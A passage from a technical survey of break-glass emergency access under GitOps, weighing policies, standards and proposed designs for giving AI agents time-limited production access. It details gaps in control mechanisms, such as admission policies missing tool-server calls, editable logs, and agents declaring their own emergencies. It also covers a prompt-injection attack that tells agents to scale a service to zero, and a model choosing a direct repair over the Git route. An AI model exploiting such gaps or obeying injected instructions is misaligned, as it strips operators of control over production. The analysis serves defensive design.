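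Octopus Deploy goes further on approval than the others, advising that more than one person approve emergency access. It also advises that the access expire automatically and that the log record who changed what, when and why. Its advice to log and time-limit any suspension is missing from ADR 0025. It expects the team to commit the changes worth keeping and turn reconciliation back on, but sets no deadline for either.

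| | Comptech Lab | GitLab | AWS | Octopus Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Incident that neither Argo CD nor a merge request can fix within 15 minutes | Severity 1 or 2, main checks down, fix needs a Chef change | Login system down, security incident, key staff absent | Exceptional cases, such as emergency response |
| **Approver** | None for most changes; a second reviewer for forbidden ones | None; the engineer may merge alone | Not stated | More than one person |
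| **Duration** | Change lasts at most 24 hours unless back-ported; access has no limit | Until the fix merges on the main server | "Temporary", no figure | Automatic expiry, no figure |
| **Record** | Issue, command log, saved states, audit file | Git history, incident timeline, follow-up issue | Alerts on use, auditable access | Who, what, when and why |
| **Back-port deadline** | 24 hours, or revert | "ASAP" | None | Required, no deadline |

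A team could reasonably use GitLab's second route where possible, require ADR 0025's record and deadline where it isn't, and apply Octopus Deploy's limits on access and suspension in both cases.

### What formal standards add

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of safeguards for American federal agencies. Under AC-2, its section on accounts, activating an emergency account "may bypass normal account authorization processes". Under an optional addition, AC-2(2), the system automatically removes or disables such accounts after a set time, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". Each organisation chooses the time, and Tenable's *Big Sur*, a security check for Apple computers, uses 72 hours.

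NIST separates emergency accounts from "accounts of last resort", which stay available permanently for use when, for example, the network is down. Automatic expiry under AC-2(2) does not apply to accounts of last resort. Many teams would call both kinds "break-glass", but a team that gives an agent a permanent account labeled "for emergencies only" has created an account of last resort and can't cite AC-2(2) as its safeguard.

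Under NIST's control enhancement CM-3(7), organisations review the system for unauthorised changes, at intervals or after events they define. CM-6 is closer to the back-port, since it requires organisations to "identify, document, and approve any deviations" from established settings, but it sets no deadline. NIST also lists two-person approval for sensitive commands as an option, but warns organisations to weigh its risks where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

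Banks and other financial firms in the EU have firmer duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), detailed in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Article 17 of the regulation covers all changes to systems, so at a bank it would cover a change to the payments service's memory limit. Firms must ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. They also need safeguards for emergency changes, and procedures to "document, re-evaluate, assess, and approve emergency changes after their implementation".

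The last clause lets a bank act first but still requires approval afterwards. A bank engineer who used GitLab's self-merge would presumably need an independent colleague to approve it later, and GitLab's second merge request on the main server could serve as that approval. The regulation does not set a deadline in hours. Comptech Lab's 24-hour rule is stricter on timing than either formal text, but a platform with one operator could not meet the requirement for an independent approver.

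Article 21 also requires firms to withdraw access "without undue delay" once it is no longer necessary, and to limit shared accounts so that users remain identifiable. A bank copying GitLab's runbook would have to justify the shared administrator account and track who used it.

### The same rules with an agent as the operator

Comptech Lab describes break-glass as the case where "the cluster needs a human" to change it directly. Neither the policy nor the procedure mentions AI agents, and none of the steps would detect one. An agent running in the engineer's terminal could open the issue, save the files, run the command and fill in the template.

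Declaring the emergency is the easiest step to hand over to an agent. Comptech Lab expects its alerting tools to open incident issues automatically as those tools mature. An agent with permission to open issues could therefore meet the first condition by itself. It could also do so without declaring an emergency, because "imminent production impact" is enough.

It is harder to judge whether Git is too slow, although parts of that judgment are measurable. A program can look up how long the last fifty merge requests took and whether Argo CD is healthy. Whether the correction can wait fifteen minutes depends on how the outage is affecting customers, which the agent may have misunderstood. Requiring four conditions adds less protection than it appears to, because one misunderstanding can satisfy several of them. If the agent wrongly passes each condition one time in ten, it would wrongly pass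 all four once in 10,000 cases if the errors were independent, but once in ten if they all came from the same misread alert. A tired engineer can make the same mistake, but when the agent has to ask for access and somebody else classifies the incident, a second person checks the evidence before access is granted.

An agent that does both can also create the conditions for an exception without intending to deceive anyone. If it spends ten of the fifteen minutes investigating the payments crash before proposing a fix, it no longer has time for even the fast Git route, which takes six. The agent's own earlier change may also have caused the outage, which then counts as an emergency and entitles the agent to make another change.

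A team can reduce this risk by not letting the agent decide what counts as an emergency. The trigger could be an alert on failed payments with a threshold set in advance, and the clock could start when the alert fires. The agent should not be able to edit the alert or its threshold. Preset alerts don't cover emergencies that nobody foresaw, so a person would have to decide in those cases.

Human approval also mostly disappears when an agent replaces the engineer. ADR 0025 depends on a trained engineer applying the gate honestly to her own request, and she only has to notify the lead. If an agent takes her place and the other steps stay the same, no person has to agree to the change before it happens. AWS's hardware login is a stronger barrier because someone normally has to be present to use the device, but it fails if the engineer logs in and leaves the session open for the agent.

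ADR 0025's command log takes the actor's name from the account that runs the command, so if the agent uses the engineer's account, the record shows that she made the change. Comptech Lab may already have this ambiguity in its ordinary work. The Overview lists policies called "Subagent-First Workflow" and "Parallel Agent Worktree Isolation", which suggests that AI agents do some of that work, but Comptech Lab's *platform-gitops MR mechanics* puts a single administrator's name on every commit, with no line for a co-author. Giving the agent its own account would fix this. It is also consistent with Article 20 of the EU rules, which requires firms to identify uniquely both the people and the systems that access their information. The record should also name the person who let the agent act.

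An agent might draft the back-port within minutes, which would justify a deadline much shorter than 24 hours. But an agent can't be responsible for the back-port in the way an engineer is, so a named human needs to own it from the start. That owner could be busy, because an agent could make forty direct changes in a night when an engineer might make two, and each change would have its own issue, record and merge request. The quarterly review could fail under that volume, as the Porto hospital's designers feared their notifications would.

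At the review, people ask why the operator thought Git was too slow. An engineer can describe what she saw and feared, but an agent's explanation may be fluent and still not match what drove its decision. Reviewers would do better to rely on the alert data, the command log and the API server's request log, and the agent should not be able to alter any of these. In ADR 0025, the command log is an ordinary file on the operator's machine, so whoever runs the commands can edit it.

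### Guidance that names agents

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* does mention agents, but it covers the opposite emergency, in which the agents fail and people take over the work by hand. It recommends fixed triggers, such as "agent error rate exceeds 50% for 15 minutes", so that nobody has to debate whether to step in. It also recommends that teams store the manual instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the agents, keep offline copies, talk through the steps every quarter, and carry them out in a test environment twice a year. A test run like that would have exposed the wildcard mistake in Comptech Lab's commands.

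A team that gives an agent emergency access needs this kind of runbook as well. The outage that takes down the payments service may also take down the agent or its model provider, and the engineers who then have to make the change may be out of practice.

Red Hat reports a norm, rather than a procedure, for agents that act on production. At a customer roundtable at its 2026 summit, participants agreed that "full autonomy is not an option". They preferred to have agents analyse the system, write a plan and draft a ticket for engineers to approve. The agent then carries out only what the engineers explicitly authorised. This is a vendor's summary of what some customers favoured, and it includes no emergency provisions, such as a time limit, a rule for when nobody answers, or a requirement to back-port the change to Git.

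None of these documents allows an agent to open an exception on its own. A team that follows the roundtable's model keeps a person involved at the step where ADR 0025 has only a notification, but waiting for that person can cancel the advantage of direct access.

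## Proposed designs for temporary agent access

Several engineers have published designs that aim to keep an agent's requests small enough for an engineer to judge quickly at three in the morning, and to end the agent's permission even if everyone forgets to revoke it. Most are architectures or prototypes, and few come with measurements. A design can show which mistakes a mechanism would stop if everything around it worked as assumed, but not how people and agents would use it in a real outage. None of the publications below reports a trial in one.

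### Requesting access

The Argo CD Ephemeral Access extension temporarily gives a user a role with more permissions in Argo CD. Its developers introduced it at a conference in November 2024. According to the talk's summary on Sched (2024), full-time control over production applications through Argo CD's web interface is risky because people can use it to make direct changes that cause drift. With the extension, users request that control when they need it.

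The extension's code documentation on pkg.go.dev lists the steps. The extension checks that the user has no other request in progress for the same application and role, and that the user is eligible for the role. It then calls a plugin, a program that contains the team's rules for granting access. If the plugin approves the request, the extension adds the user to a role in the Argo CD project that contains the application. When the access period ends, it removes the user from the role. If the team hasn't installed a plugin, the extension grants the role to any eligible user who asks.

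Retsema (2025), in *Least Privileged access in ArgoCD*, describes a plugin for ServiceNow, a system that companies use to track changes and incidents. The plugin uses a label on the Argo CD application to find its entry in the company's inventory, and denies the request if the entry's status is, for example, "Retired" or "Stolen". Otherwise, it looks for an approved, active change ticket that is ready to implement, with a start date no more than a week in the past and an end date no more than a week in the future. If it finds one, it grants access and adds a note to the ticket recording who received access and for how long. The plugin is working software, but Retsema gives no figures on its use.

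For an outage, a team would probably adapt the plugin to look for an open incident instead. The check would still be loose, because a user can't specify which ticket a request is for and the plugin accepts the first valid one that ServiceNow returns. An agent that wants to patch the payments service could get access because of a colleague's ticket for unrelated work on the same service. The plugin also doesn't check whether the user's later actions match the ticket. An agent that is allowed to open incidents could justify its own request, as it could under Comptech Lab's policy.

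Retsema also provides "exclusion roles" for when ServiceNow is failing or nobody has time to fill in a ticket. The plugin grants these roles immediately, without checking for a ticket, and logs a warning. Retsema suggests reserving them for incident managers or senior staff who can tell when a bypass is justified. An agent with an exclusion role would get access whenever it asked, and the logged warning would be the only safeguard.

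### Issuing the credential

An Ephemeral Access grant lasts four hours by default. When Retsema wrote in June 2025, a plugin could refuse a request but couldn't shorten the grant. If the change ticket ended before the grant did, Retsema's plugin scheduled a job to delete the access request when the ticket ended, which revoked the permission. The job then deleted its own schedule, which also deleted its logs. Argo CD's web page still showed the original expiry time, so users had to rely on a separate message from the plugin. An agent that read only the official expiry field would have planned around the wrong deadline. The maintainers had agreed to let plugins shorten a grant, but not extend it, in a later release.

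An agent also needs a way to log in to Argo CD, and that login may be permanent. According to Red Hat's *Access control and user management*, an API token for a local Argo CD user never expires unless the administrator sets a lifetime. Even then, Argo CD renews the token automatically before it expires, unless someone turns renewal off. Adding a temporary role to a permanent login is useful only if the login has very few permissions without that role.

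Kubernetes offers temporary access at a lower level. Programs act in a cluster through identities called service accounts, and Kubernetes can issue a service account a token that expires after a set time. The token only identifies the calling account. The permissions come from roles attached to the account, and those don't expire by themselves.

A team can therefore review the agent's emergency role in advance, as Comptech Lab's ban on granting rights would require, and activate it during an incident by issuing a token. The agent must not be able to issue the token to itself. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) excludes permission to create tokens, read secrets, run commands inside containers or edit access rules from agents' roles, because each leads directly to wider access.

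*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a broker, a separate service that obtains a new token for each approved change and makes the change itself. The prototype requests Kubernetes tokens that last 60 seconds. That figure is doubtful because Kubernetes ordinarily refuses to issue a service account token for less than ten minutes, so anyone copying the design would need to check what lifetime the cluster actually gives. Commercial cloud services have a similar feature for people and programs. Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.privilegedaccessmanager.v1* describes one that grants access once the required approvals are in and removes it after the requested duration.

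### What expiry cannot do

Changes made with a credential stay in place after it expires. If the agent raised the payments service's memory limit to 1 GiB, the limit stays at 1 GiB while the repository still lists 512 MiB. Objects that the agent created also remain, so a scheduled job would keep running and a new access rule would stay in effect.

Ten minutes is also a long time for a program. He and Yu measured a typical direct Kubernetes change at 12.5 milliseconds. At that rate, a script making changes one after another could make 48,000 in ten minutes. An agent that calls its model before each step would make far fewer, but agents can write scripts. A single API call can also destroy data, as in the PocketOS incident described later.

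Podala Narasimha therefore limits the number of changes as well as the time, giving each agent a budget of changes per time window. A *circuit breaker* stops the agent and hands the incident to a person after several failed repairs of the same object, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that set off the alert. For the payments service, a budget of three changes would restrict the agent much more than a ten-minute token.

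Approvals can be revoked before they expire. Every approval carries a single number used by the broker, and raising that number invalidates all approvals that carry the old one. In He and Yu's tests, the broker began refusing old approvals 2.6 seconds later on average and 5.2 seconds later at most, because it checked the number every five seconds. The broker checks an approval before obtaining a credential, so revocation doesn't recall credentials already issued. On AWS, these last at least 15 minutes.

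Podala Narasimha recommends a kill switch that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its containers, blocks its network access and ends its sessions, all at once. The paper also recommends that the team rehearse using it. It reasons that revoking the identity alone should stop the agent even if its process keeps running, because every route to production depends on that identity. This holds only if the team has found every route to production.

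### Admission policies for agents

Kubernetes roles are too coarse to make an agent's emergency access safe. A role can allow an account to change the number of copies of a service, but it can't allow two copies and forbid zero. An admission policy can make this distinction because the API server checks the content of each change against it.

Podala Narasimha gives an example that applies to requests from service accounts in a namespace called `agents`. It covers Deployments and StatefulSets, the two kinds of object that most long-running services use. Under this policy, an agent may not:

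- change anything in the agents' own namespace or in namespaces whose names begin with `kube-`, where Kubernetes keeps its own components
- delete a Deployment or StatefulSet
- scale one to zero.

If an agent tries to delete a service, the policy blocks the request and returns an error message with instructions to open a GitOps pull request. The API server enforces the policy, so calling the API directly with a stolen token doesn't bypass it.

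As printed, though, the policy would miss the agent that Podala Narasimha designed it for. In the full architecture, the agent can't call the Kubernetes API directly. It sends its requests through a gateway to a *tool server*, a program that holds the credentials and makes the call. The tool servers run in a different namespace, so the account name on their calls doesn't match the policy. Podala Narasimha does write, in the list of components, that admission policies should cover both agent and tool identities, but the example covers only the agents. Podala Narasimha also suggests having the tool server act in the name of the engineer who asked for the work, to keep the agent within that person's rights. The policy would miss those calls too, because the API server would apply its policies to the engineer's name.

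The policy would probably not block a change made through Argo CD either, because Argo CD normally changes the cluster under its own account, no matter who clicked the button or merged the commit. If an agent follows the advice in the error message and opens a pull request that scales the payments service to zero, the reviewer has to catch it, because the policy won't stop the change once somebody merges it.

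The rule against scaling to zero may also have a gap. It accepts any object that doesn't state a number of copies, and Kubernetes can leave the number out of a scaling request when it is zero. A team should test the rule with an ordinary scaling command before relying on it. Even if the rule works, an agent can still stop the payments service, for example by setting its memory limit to 1 MiB or pointing it to a container image that doesn't exist. A short list of permitted changes is therefore safer for an emergency role than a list of forbidden ones.

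### Approving one exact action

Podala Narasimha combines the admission policy with limits on how independently an agent may act. The limits depend on the kind of action and on the environment:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observe** (read logs and settings) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| **Propose** (open a pull request, do a dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges |
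| **Act** (change the running system) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| **Destroy** (delete) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

Raising the payments service's limit directly would be an "act" in production. The gateway holds the agent's call and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments, and a preview of the change. If she approves, the gateway stores a time-limited approval with a *hash* of the tool's name and arguments. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. The gateway can therefore refuse the call if the agent changes 1 GiB to 1 MiB after the approval.

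Podala Narasimha describes the evaluation as analytical and reports no measurements of attacks stopped, delay or cost. The proposed experiments include measuring how many approvals each incident needs and how long the approvals take.

Two other designs address ways an approved action can go wrong even if its arguments stay the same. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the step before the broker, where a policy system decides whether to certify an agent's proposal. The certificate records the action and the evidence behind the decision, such as measurements and tickets. Before making the change, the broker checks that the live system is still consistent with that evidence. If a colleague has since moved the payments service to larger machines, an approval based on the earlier setup no longer counts.

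The same design sends riskier proposals through stricter checks, using a score:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

The score combines five weighted terms: the number of resources and services affected (B), any increase in privilege (P), the sensitivity of the data (D), how hard the change is to reverse (I), and how uncertain the evidence is (U). Security engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents. A memory increase on one service would score low on most terms. But monitoring data is often missing during an outage, which raises U, so the system could require more checks when the team has the least time for them. He and Yu tested a prototype with 500 sample proposals over 2,500 attempts and describe the results as preliminary.

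Their other design covers the moment of execution. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, describe three ways in which the executed action can differ from the approved one:

- An agent with approval to take a test machine out of service presents the approval with a production database machine as the target.
- Two tasks present the same approval at the same moment, and two gateways each accept it.
- The reply to a successful call gets lost, so the agent repeats the call and the change happens twice.

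How much a repeat matters depends on the action. Setting the memory limit to 1 GiB twice has the same result as setting it once, but restarting the service twice interrupts customers twice.

KedgeFlow gives each approval a single-use allowance in a store that all gateways share. A gateway has to mark the allowance as used before it sends the change, and the store lets only one gateway mark it. If the reply gets lost, the allowance stays used and the system records the outcome as unknown. Someone then has to find out what happened before anyone can get a new approval. This prevents accidental repeats, but it can delay a repair if the original change never arrived.

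He and Yu tested this with 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 allowances, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance. When 32 calls reached the gateway at once with the same approval, only one change went through. After a simulated lost reply, a second call produced no further change. When they deliberately set a permissive policy, the system approved and carried out a harmful action, as they expected. The tests ran on a single workstation against a mock target. Scripts played the compromised agent, so the tests don't measure how often a real model would attempt such actions. The results support the claim that the shared store prevents double use, but He and Yu did not test crashes, real Kubernetes targets or gateways on separate machines.

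Actions that are each approved correctly can still cause harm in combination. In He and Yu's example, a service needs two of its three machines, and two agents each get approval to take a different machine out of service. Each approval is sensible when given, but together they cause an outage. KedgeFlow doesn't coordinate separate approvals. A team could avoid the problem by letting only one agent at a time make changes to a service.

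### Whether agents may hold emergency credentials

He and Yu's broker is the strictest design in its handling of emergencies. An agent never holds a credential that can change production. The broker checks each certificate's signature, dates and policy version, whether the certificate has been revoked or already used, and whether the live system has changed. It then obtains a credential, makes the change and signs a record of the result. Break-glass access is separate, and only people can use it. An operator signs an override, which the broker checks against an emergency policy and which triggers an alert.

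The best argument for this rule is that outsiders can influence what an agent reads. Podala Narasimha describes an attack in which a compromised program logs an instruction for any agent that reads it to scale the checkout service to zero to free capacity. If an agent with an emergency credential obeys, whoever planted the instruction has effectively used the credential. Emergency access makes such an attack especially dangerous because it is designed to skip checks. An attacker who can cause an outage could also trigger that access. He and Yu argue that a compromised agent can't make an uncertified change, but they assume that the agent can't reach break-glass credentials.

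He and Yu found that the checks themselves take little time. For a Kubernetes change, the broker added about 28 milliseconds, mostly for reading the live state and obtaining the token. That figure excludes the certification step, including any wait for a person. In the attack tests, they sent the broker 1,000 requests for each of nine kinds of fault, such as expired or altered requests, and it blocked them all. The tests used prepared requests and simulated network failures, and He and Yu had built the software being tested. The paper's text gives 105.2 milliseconds for obtaining an AWS credential, but its tables give 46.7.

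The broker proposed by He and Yu doesn't work with GitOps without modification. Kubernetes would refuse changes to protected namespaces from any account except the broker's, but Argo CD and Flux need to write to those namespaces. A team using either controller would therefore have to exempt it, and an agent that can merge its own pull requests could then change production without going through the broker.

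Other designs let agents do more. Podala Narasimha's design lets an agent change production directly once a person has approved that specific call. Google's actuation gateway, covered in the next section, is a deployed system that places checks between agents and production. Ephemeral Access would give an agent even more freedom if a team let the agent use it, since the agent could then do anything its temporary role allows for up to four hours.

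The case for such a window is that repairs often take several attempts. If 1 GiB isn't enough memory for the payments service, an agent with a ten-minute window can try 2 GiB immediately, while an agent that needs approval for each call has to wait for another approval. Strict designs can also fail along with the system they protect. The broker starts refusing all requests within about five seconds of losing contact with the revocation service, and He and Yu acknowledge that a broker outage blocks all agent changes. The human override they describe also goes through the broker, so people would need another way to make changes during an outage.

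Many companies provide emergency access through a standing account. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, object that such accounts are always available to attackers too. They propose an emergency account that can only request temporary permissions. Several people would have to approve the request, the permissions would expire automatically, and the security team would get an alert immediately. The objection applies to people's accounts as much as to agents', so reserving break-glass access for people doesn't answer it.

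Bistolfi and colleagues' main example is weaker than their argument. They attribute a breach at Microsoft to an account with the kind of access they argue against, but they also describe it as an old test account that had gathered privileges over time. The breach shows the danger of forgotten permissions more than of emergency accounts. Their white paper, which promotes an architecture for controlling access to data, reports no tests. Their proposal also requires a working approval system and several people to respond, which is why NIST allows permanent accounts of last resort.

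The designs by He and Yu and by Podala Narasimha both keep production credentials away from the model. The remaining question is whether an agent should ever be allowed to act alone in an emergency. If an engineer is available, she can approve a specific change and the agent doesn't need emergency powers. The case for those powers rests on outages in which nobody answers and the damage grows quickly. A team can prepare for such outages by approving a narrow repair in advance, such as raising the payments service's memory limit to at most 2 GiB, no more than three times a night. He and Yu's certificates can carry limits of this kind. Advance approval is safer than a general emergency credential, but it only covers failures that somebody foresaw.

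### A ten-minute request from start to finish

Suppose the payments service starts crashing at 3:00 in the morning, and without temporary access the team can only deploy a fix through the slow Git route. The team has combined the mechanisms above, so its agent requests ten minutes of access to patch one deployment. The times are illustrative.

1. **3:00, request.** The agent asks to raise the memory limit of the `payments` deployment from 512 MiB to 1 GiB and gives the incident number. A plugin confirms that the incident is open, that it concerns the payments service, and that the alerting system opened it rather than the agent.

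2. **3:08, approval.** It takes eight minutes to wake the on-call engineer. She reads the exact patch and approves it, and the gateway stores its hash. She then suspends reconciliation for the payments service, because self-heal would otherwise undo the patch within seconds. She sets an alert to remind her to resume it.

3. **3:08, issue.** The tool server receives a ten-minute token for a service account whose role covers only this deployment. The agent never sees the token. A Kubernetes role can't restrict changes to one field, so an admission policy that matches the tool server's account refuses any change except to the memory limit.

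4. **3:08, use.** The gateway checks the hash and marks the single-use allowance as spent. The patch itself includes a test that the limit is still 512 MiB, so it fails if somebody else has changed the limit since 3:00. Testing that one value works better than requiring the whole deployment to be unchanged, because Kubernetes updates a deployment's recorded status every time its containers crash.

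5. **3:10, result.** The containers restart with 1 GiB and the service recovers. If the reply to the patch had got lost, the tool server would have read the current limit before anyone tried again. If 1 GiB had been too little, the agent would have needed a new approval even though its token was still valid, unless the engineer had approved a range.

6. **3:18, expiry.** The token stops working. The limit is still 1 GiB, the repository still says 512 MiB, and reconciliation is still suspended. The engineer has to merge the new limit into Git before she resumes it.

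Revoking the token could have prevented the patch but not undone it. If the engineer had noticed at 3:09 that the diagnosis was wrong, she could have revoked the token to block further changes, but she would have had to change the limit back from 1 GiB separately.

The repair took 10.2 minutes, including 0.2 for drafting the patch. At the earlier illustrative costs, the 9.8 minutes saved over the slow Git route are worth $9,800, less than the $13,000 expected cost of bypassing Git. The $13,000 figure is for a change that nobody reviewed beforehand. If the engineer's approval and the narrow role reduce the added risk of a harmful change from 2% to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $5,500 and the exception is worthwhile.

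Making the change directly still isn't worthwhile compared with the fast Git route. When the engineer is already on the incident call, her approval takes one minute and the direct change takes 3.2 minutes in total, compared with six through Git. Saving 2.8 minutes is worth $2,800, about half the expected cost of the direct change.

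## Which route deployed incident-response agents take

Several companies already run or sell operations agents, and most public information about the agents comes from their builders. These accounts are good evidence of what an agent can do and what its settings allow, but weak evidence of how often it makes a harmful change, because builders choose which incidents to describe and rarely publish their failures.

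For GitOps, these systems differ mainly in where they first make a repair. An agent can propose the repair in Git and wait for someone to merge it, or it can change the running system first and update Git afterwards. Google's agent makes its changes through a separate control plane, outside GitOps.

### Proposing the repair in Git

AWS has published a working example of the Git route that combines two agents. AWS DevOps Agent investigates incidents and writes a plan for ending them. Kiro CLI is a command-line coding agent. The sample application is a website whose servers and database AWS creates from CloudFormation templates.

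When an alarm fires, DevOps Agent looks for the cause and writes a plan. The finished plan starts a build job, which turns it into a prompt and runs Kiro on a new branch to edit the template or the application code. The job then checks the edit and opens a pull request that includes DevOps Agent's reasoning. After a developer reviews and merges it, a deployment pipeline applies the change. The pipeline pushes changes out and no controller corrects drift, so this isn't full GitOps, but the agents could do the same work with Argo CD or Flux deploying the merged changes.

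A *steering file* in the repository sets limits on what Kiro may change. Kiro may edit at most three files and may not create or delete any. It may not touch the build job's configuration, the pipeline templates or the steering file itself, and it should change nothing if the plan is ambiguous. A model can ignore instructions, so the build job also counts the changed files and checks whether any are protected before it commits. The job checks syntax too, but a template with valid syntax and the wrong memory limit would pass.

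Kiro can also run shell commands during the job without human confirmation, and the job checks only the edited files. The damage a bad command could do depends on the job's permissions. A team copying the design should let the job's account push a branch and open a pull request, but not merge or deploy.

AWS claims the whole cycle takes minutes rather than hours but gives no timings. It also says repair times fell by up to 75% for preview customers, but this best-case figure is for DevOps Agent, not the pipeline with Kiro. AWS doesn't report how long pull requests waited for a reviewer or how many were rejected. Drafting a small change faster saves little time. Faster diagnosis could save much more, but it would save the same time on the direct route.

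Some agents don't open pull requests at all. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that a team of eight AWS engineers used for 17 weeks. It read each incoming ticket, searched the runbooks and logs, and posted a comment with a likely cause and recommended steps, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers made every change themselves. In the second half of the study, the agent also compared its first comment with how the engineers had resolved the ticket and suggested edits to the runbook.

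The study doesn't show that the agent shortened incidents, although D'Antonio and Xie think it did. They had no comparison group, and the 232 "production incidents" are tickets, several of which could come from one incident. The average time to resolve an alarm ticket ranged from less than a day to almost 13 days in the first phase, and was still eight days or more in two of the last three weeks of the second phase.

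Their data on follow-up work is more relevant to the back-port. The team expected engineers to update the runbooks but didn't enforce it. In one week with 21 tickets nobody changed a runbook, and the same happened in a week with only 11. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that an agent's suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards the updates. (They report 28 runbook changes in total, but their weekly counts add up to 49.)

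AWS has since given DevOps Agent a direct route as well. Its *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a set of permissions created in June, covers "operator-approved mutations" of a customer's resources. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* explains that when an operator approves an action, the agent receives a session with a temporary policy and can do only what both that policy and its role allow. If the operator approves a change to a firewall rule, the agent can't use the session to restart a server. AWS also maintains the list of supported actions, so the agent can't write itself a wider policy.

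AWS describes read-only access for DevOps Agent to clusters on EKS, its Kubernetes service. With that access, the agent could diagnose the payments crash but not patch the service. These arrangements may not last, because AWS has introduced a successor called AWS Ops Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

### Changing the cluster first

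Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can repair the running system first and deal with Git afterwards. In a lab demonstration on 10 April 2026, Microsoft ran it on a Kubernetes cluster with two planted faults. One closely resembles the payments crash: an order service had a memory limit of 20 MiB, too low for it to start. An engineer asked the agent in chat to find and fix the problem. The agent raised the limit to 128 MiB directly in the cluster, confirmed that the service was stable at 74 MiB, and finished in about four minutes.

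In its explanation, the agent incorrectly described the 20 MiB limit as "12.8x below" the service's usual 50 MiB, which is only 2.5 times as large. The repair worked anyway, but in a real outage, an engineer asked to approve the change would have been relying on a confidently stated diagnosis with a wrong number in it.

The other fault was a CPU limit too low for a service to start. Azure Monitor, Microsoft's alerting system, raised an alert, and the agent acted without asking anyone. It found three more workloads that were short of CPU, patched all four directly, and had the cluster healthy again in about eight minutes. All four patches needed a back-port.

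For the back-port, the agent filed a GitHub issue describing the cause and the changes. The engineer running the demonstration assigned the issue to GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, which drafted a pull request to update the manifests. Azure SRE Agent can also open the pull request itself, and Microsoft expects a person to review it before the merge. Microsoft's account ends at the draft and describes this follow-up only for the CPU fault. If nobody merges the draft, the next deployment restores the old limits. There is some reason to worry about this, because engineers in the AWS runbook study often didn't act on the ready-made suggestions they received.

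Microsoft doesn't mention a GitOps controller in the setup. If Argo CD had been running with self-heal on, it would have reverted the patches unless the agent had first suspended reconciliation. The demonstration doesn't test that case.

Microsoft compares the agent's four to eight minutes with industry figures of 30 to 120 minutes for manual repairs of serious Kubernetes incidents. The comparison favors the agent because the faults were simple and deliberately introduced, and the agent had broader permissions than Microsoft recommends for production. Microsoft also claims that the agent has mitigated more than 35,000 incidents in the company's own services and saved 20,000 engineering hours, or about 34 minutes per incident. It does not say how many of those repairs changed production directly or how many made things worse.

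### Azure's permissions and defaults

Azure SRE Agent's run mode and permission level control whether it can change production by itself. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes Review mode, in which the agent proposes an action and an administrator approves or denies it, and Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* divides permission levels into Reader, for diagnosis, and Privileged, for making changes.

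| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader** | Asks for approval, then for temporary use of an administrator's permissions | Asks for temporary use of an administrator's permissions |
| **Privileged** | Asks for approval, then acts | Acts immediately |

A Reader agent therefore needs a person's approval for every change, even in Autonomous mode. When an administrator approves, the agent uses her permissions for one operation and then returns to its own. The grant is brief but covers everything she is allowed to do, whereas the designs in the previous section use a role written for one repair.

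Microsoft has made its default mode less cautious. In March 2026, it listed Review as the default for new incident response plans, and a global setting could stop any plan from going beyond it. By June, the listed default was Autonomous, and the global setting applied only to plans without a mode of their own. Microsoft still recommends Review for production incidents, so teams that follow this advice now have to change the default.

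New agents have Reader access unless somebody grants more. A team that grants Privileged access and leaves the plan on its default gives the agent standing access to production with no approval step. This isn't a break-glass exception, because the access isn't limited to emergencies and doesn't expire.

Review mode also has gaps. It covers Azure and Kubernetes commands but not every other tool. According to Microsoft, the agent can start GitHub Actions workflows, which are automated jobs attached to a repository. If one of those jobs deploys to production, the agent could presumably start it without an approval prompt, unless the team adds a separate rule for that tool. Microsoft also warns that connecting an alerting system creates a "quickstart" response plan, which runs alongside the team's own plans and can cause the same incident to be processed twice. A team that puts its own plan in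 Review mode should check the quickstart plan too.

In both modes, the agent never runs delete commands and can't use the Azure command for managing stored passwords and keys. But Microsoft lists creating a role assignment among the commands it can run, so an agent whose account is allowed to grant permissions could give them to others.

Akuity, which sells a managed version of Argo CD, lets teams set different rules for its agents in each environment. Matyushentsev explains in *Beyond Dashboards* that Akuity's on-call agent might raise a memory limit without asking in a development environment, but summarise the problem and request approval in production. A separate policy marks each of the agent's tools as automatic, subject to approval or disabled. The agents have the same permissions as the user who invoked them. It is unclear whose permissions apply when the on-call agent responds to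 an incident without a user invoking it.

Matyushentsev, who co-created Argo, doesn't explain whether the agent commits its patches to Git. If the agent doesn't, self-heal or the next sync can undo them.

### Kubernaut's choice of a direct repair

Kubernaut is an open-source system in which a language model investigates a Kubernetes alert and chooses a repair workflow, which Kubernaut then runs. Kubernaut's *Multiple Remediation Paths* reports a test in which the model could repair a fault either through Git or directly. The developers had designed the test for the Git route, but the model chose the direct one.

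The fault affected cert-manager, a Kubernetes add-on that issues and renews the certificates programs use to prove their identity when they set up an encrypted connection. Cert-manager signs certificates with a certificate authority's private key, which it reads from a Kubernetes object called a Secret. In the test, a bad commit changed cert-manager's settings to name a Secret that didn't exist. After Argo CD applied the commit, cert-manager could no longer sign certificates, and an alert fired.

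In the Git workflow, Kubernaut would have reverted the bad commit and pushed the revert. Argo CD would then have restored the old setting, and cert-manager would have signed with the original key. This takes about three minutes. The workflow has no review step in Git, so it is closer to an emergency merge than to the ordinary route.

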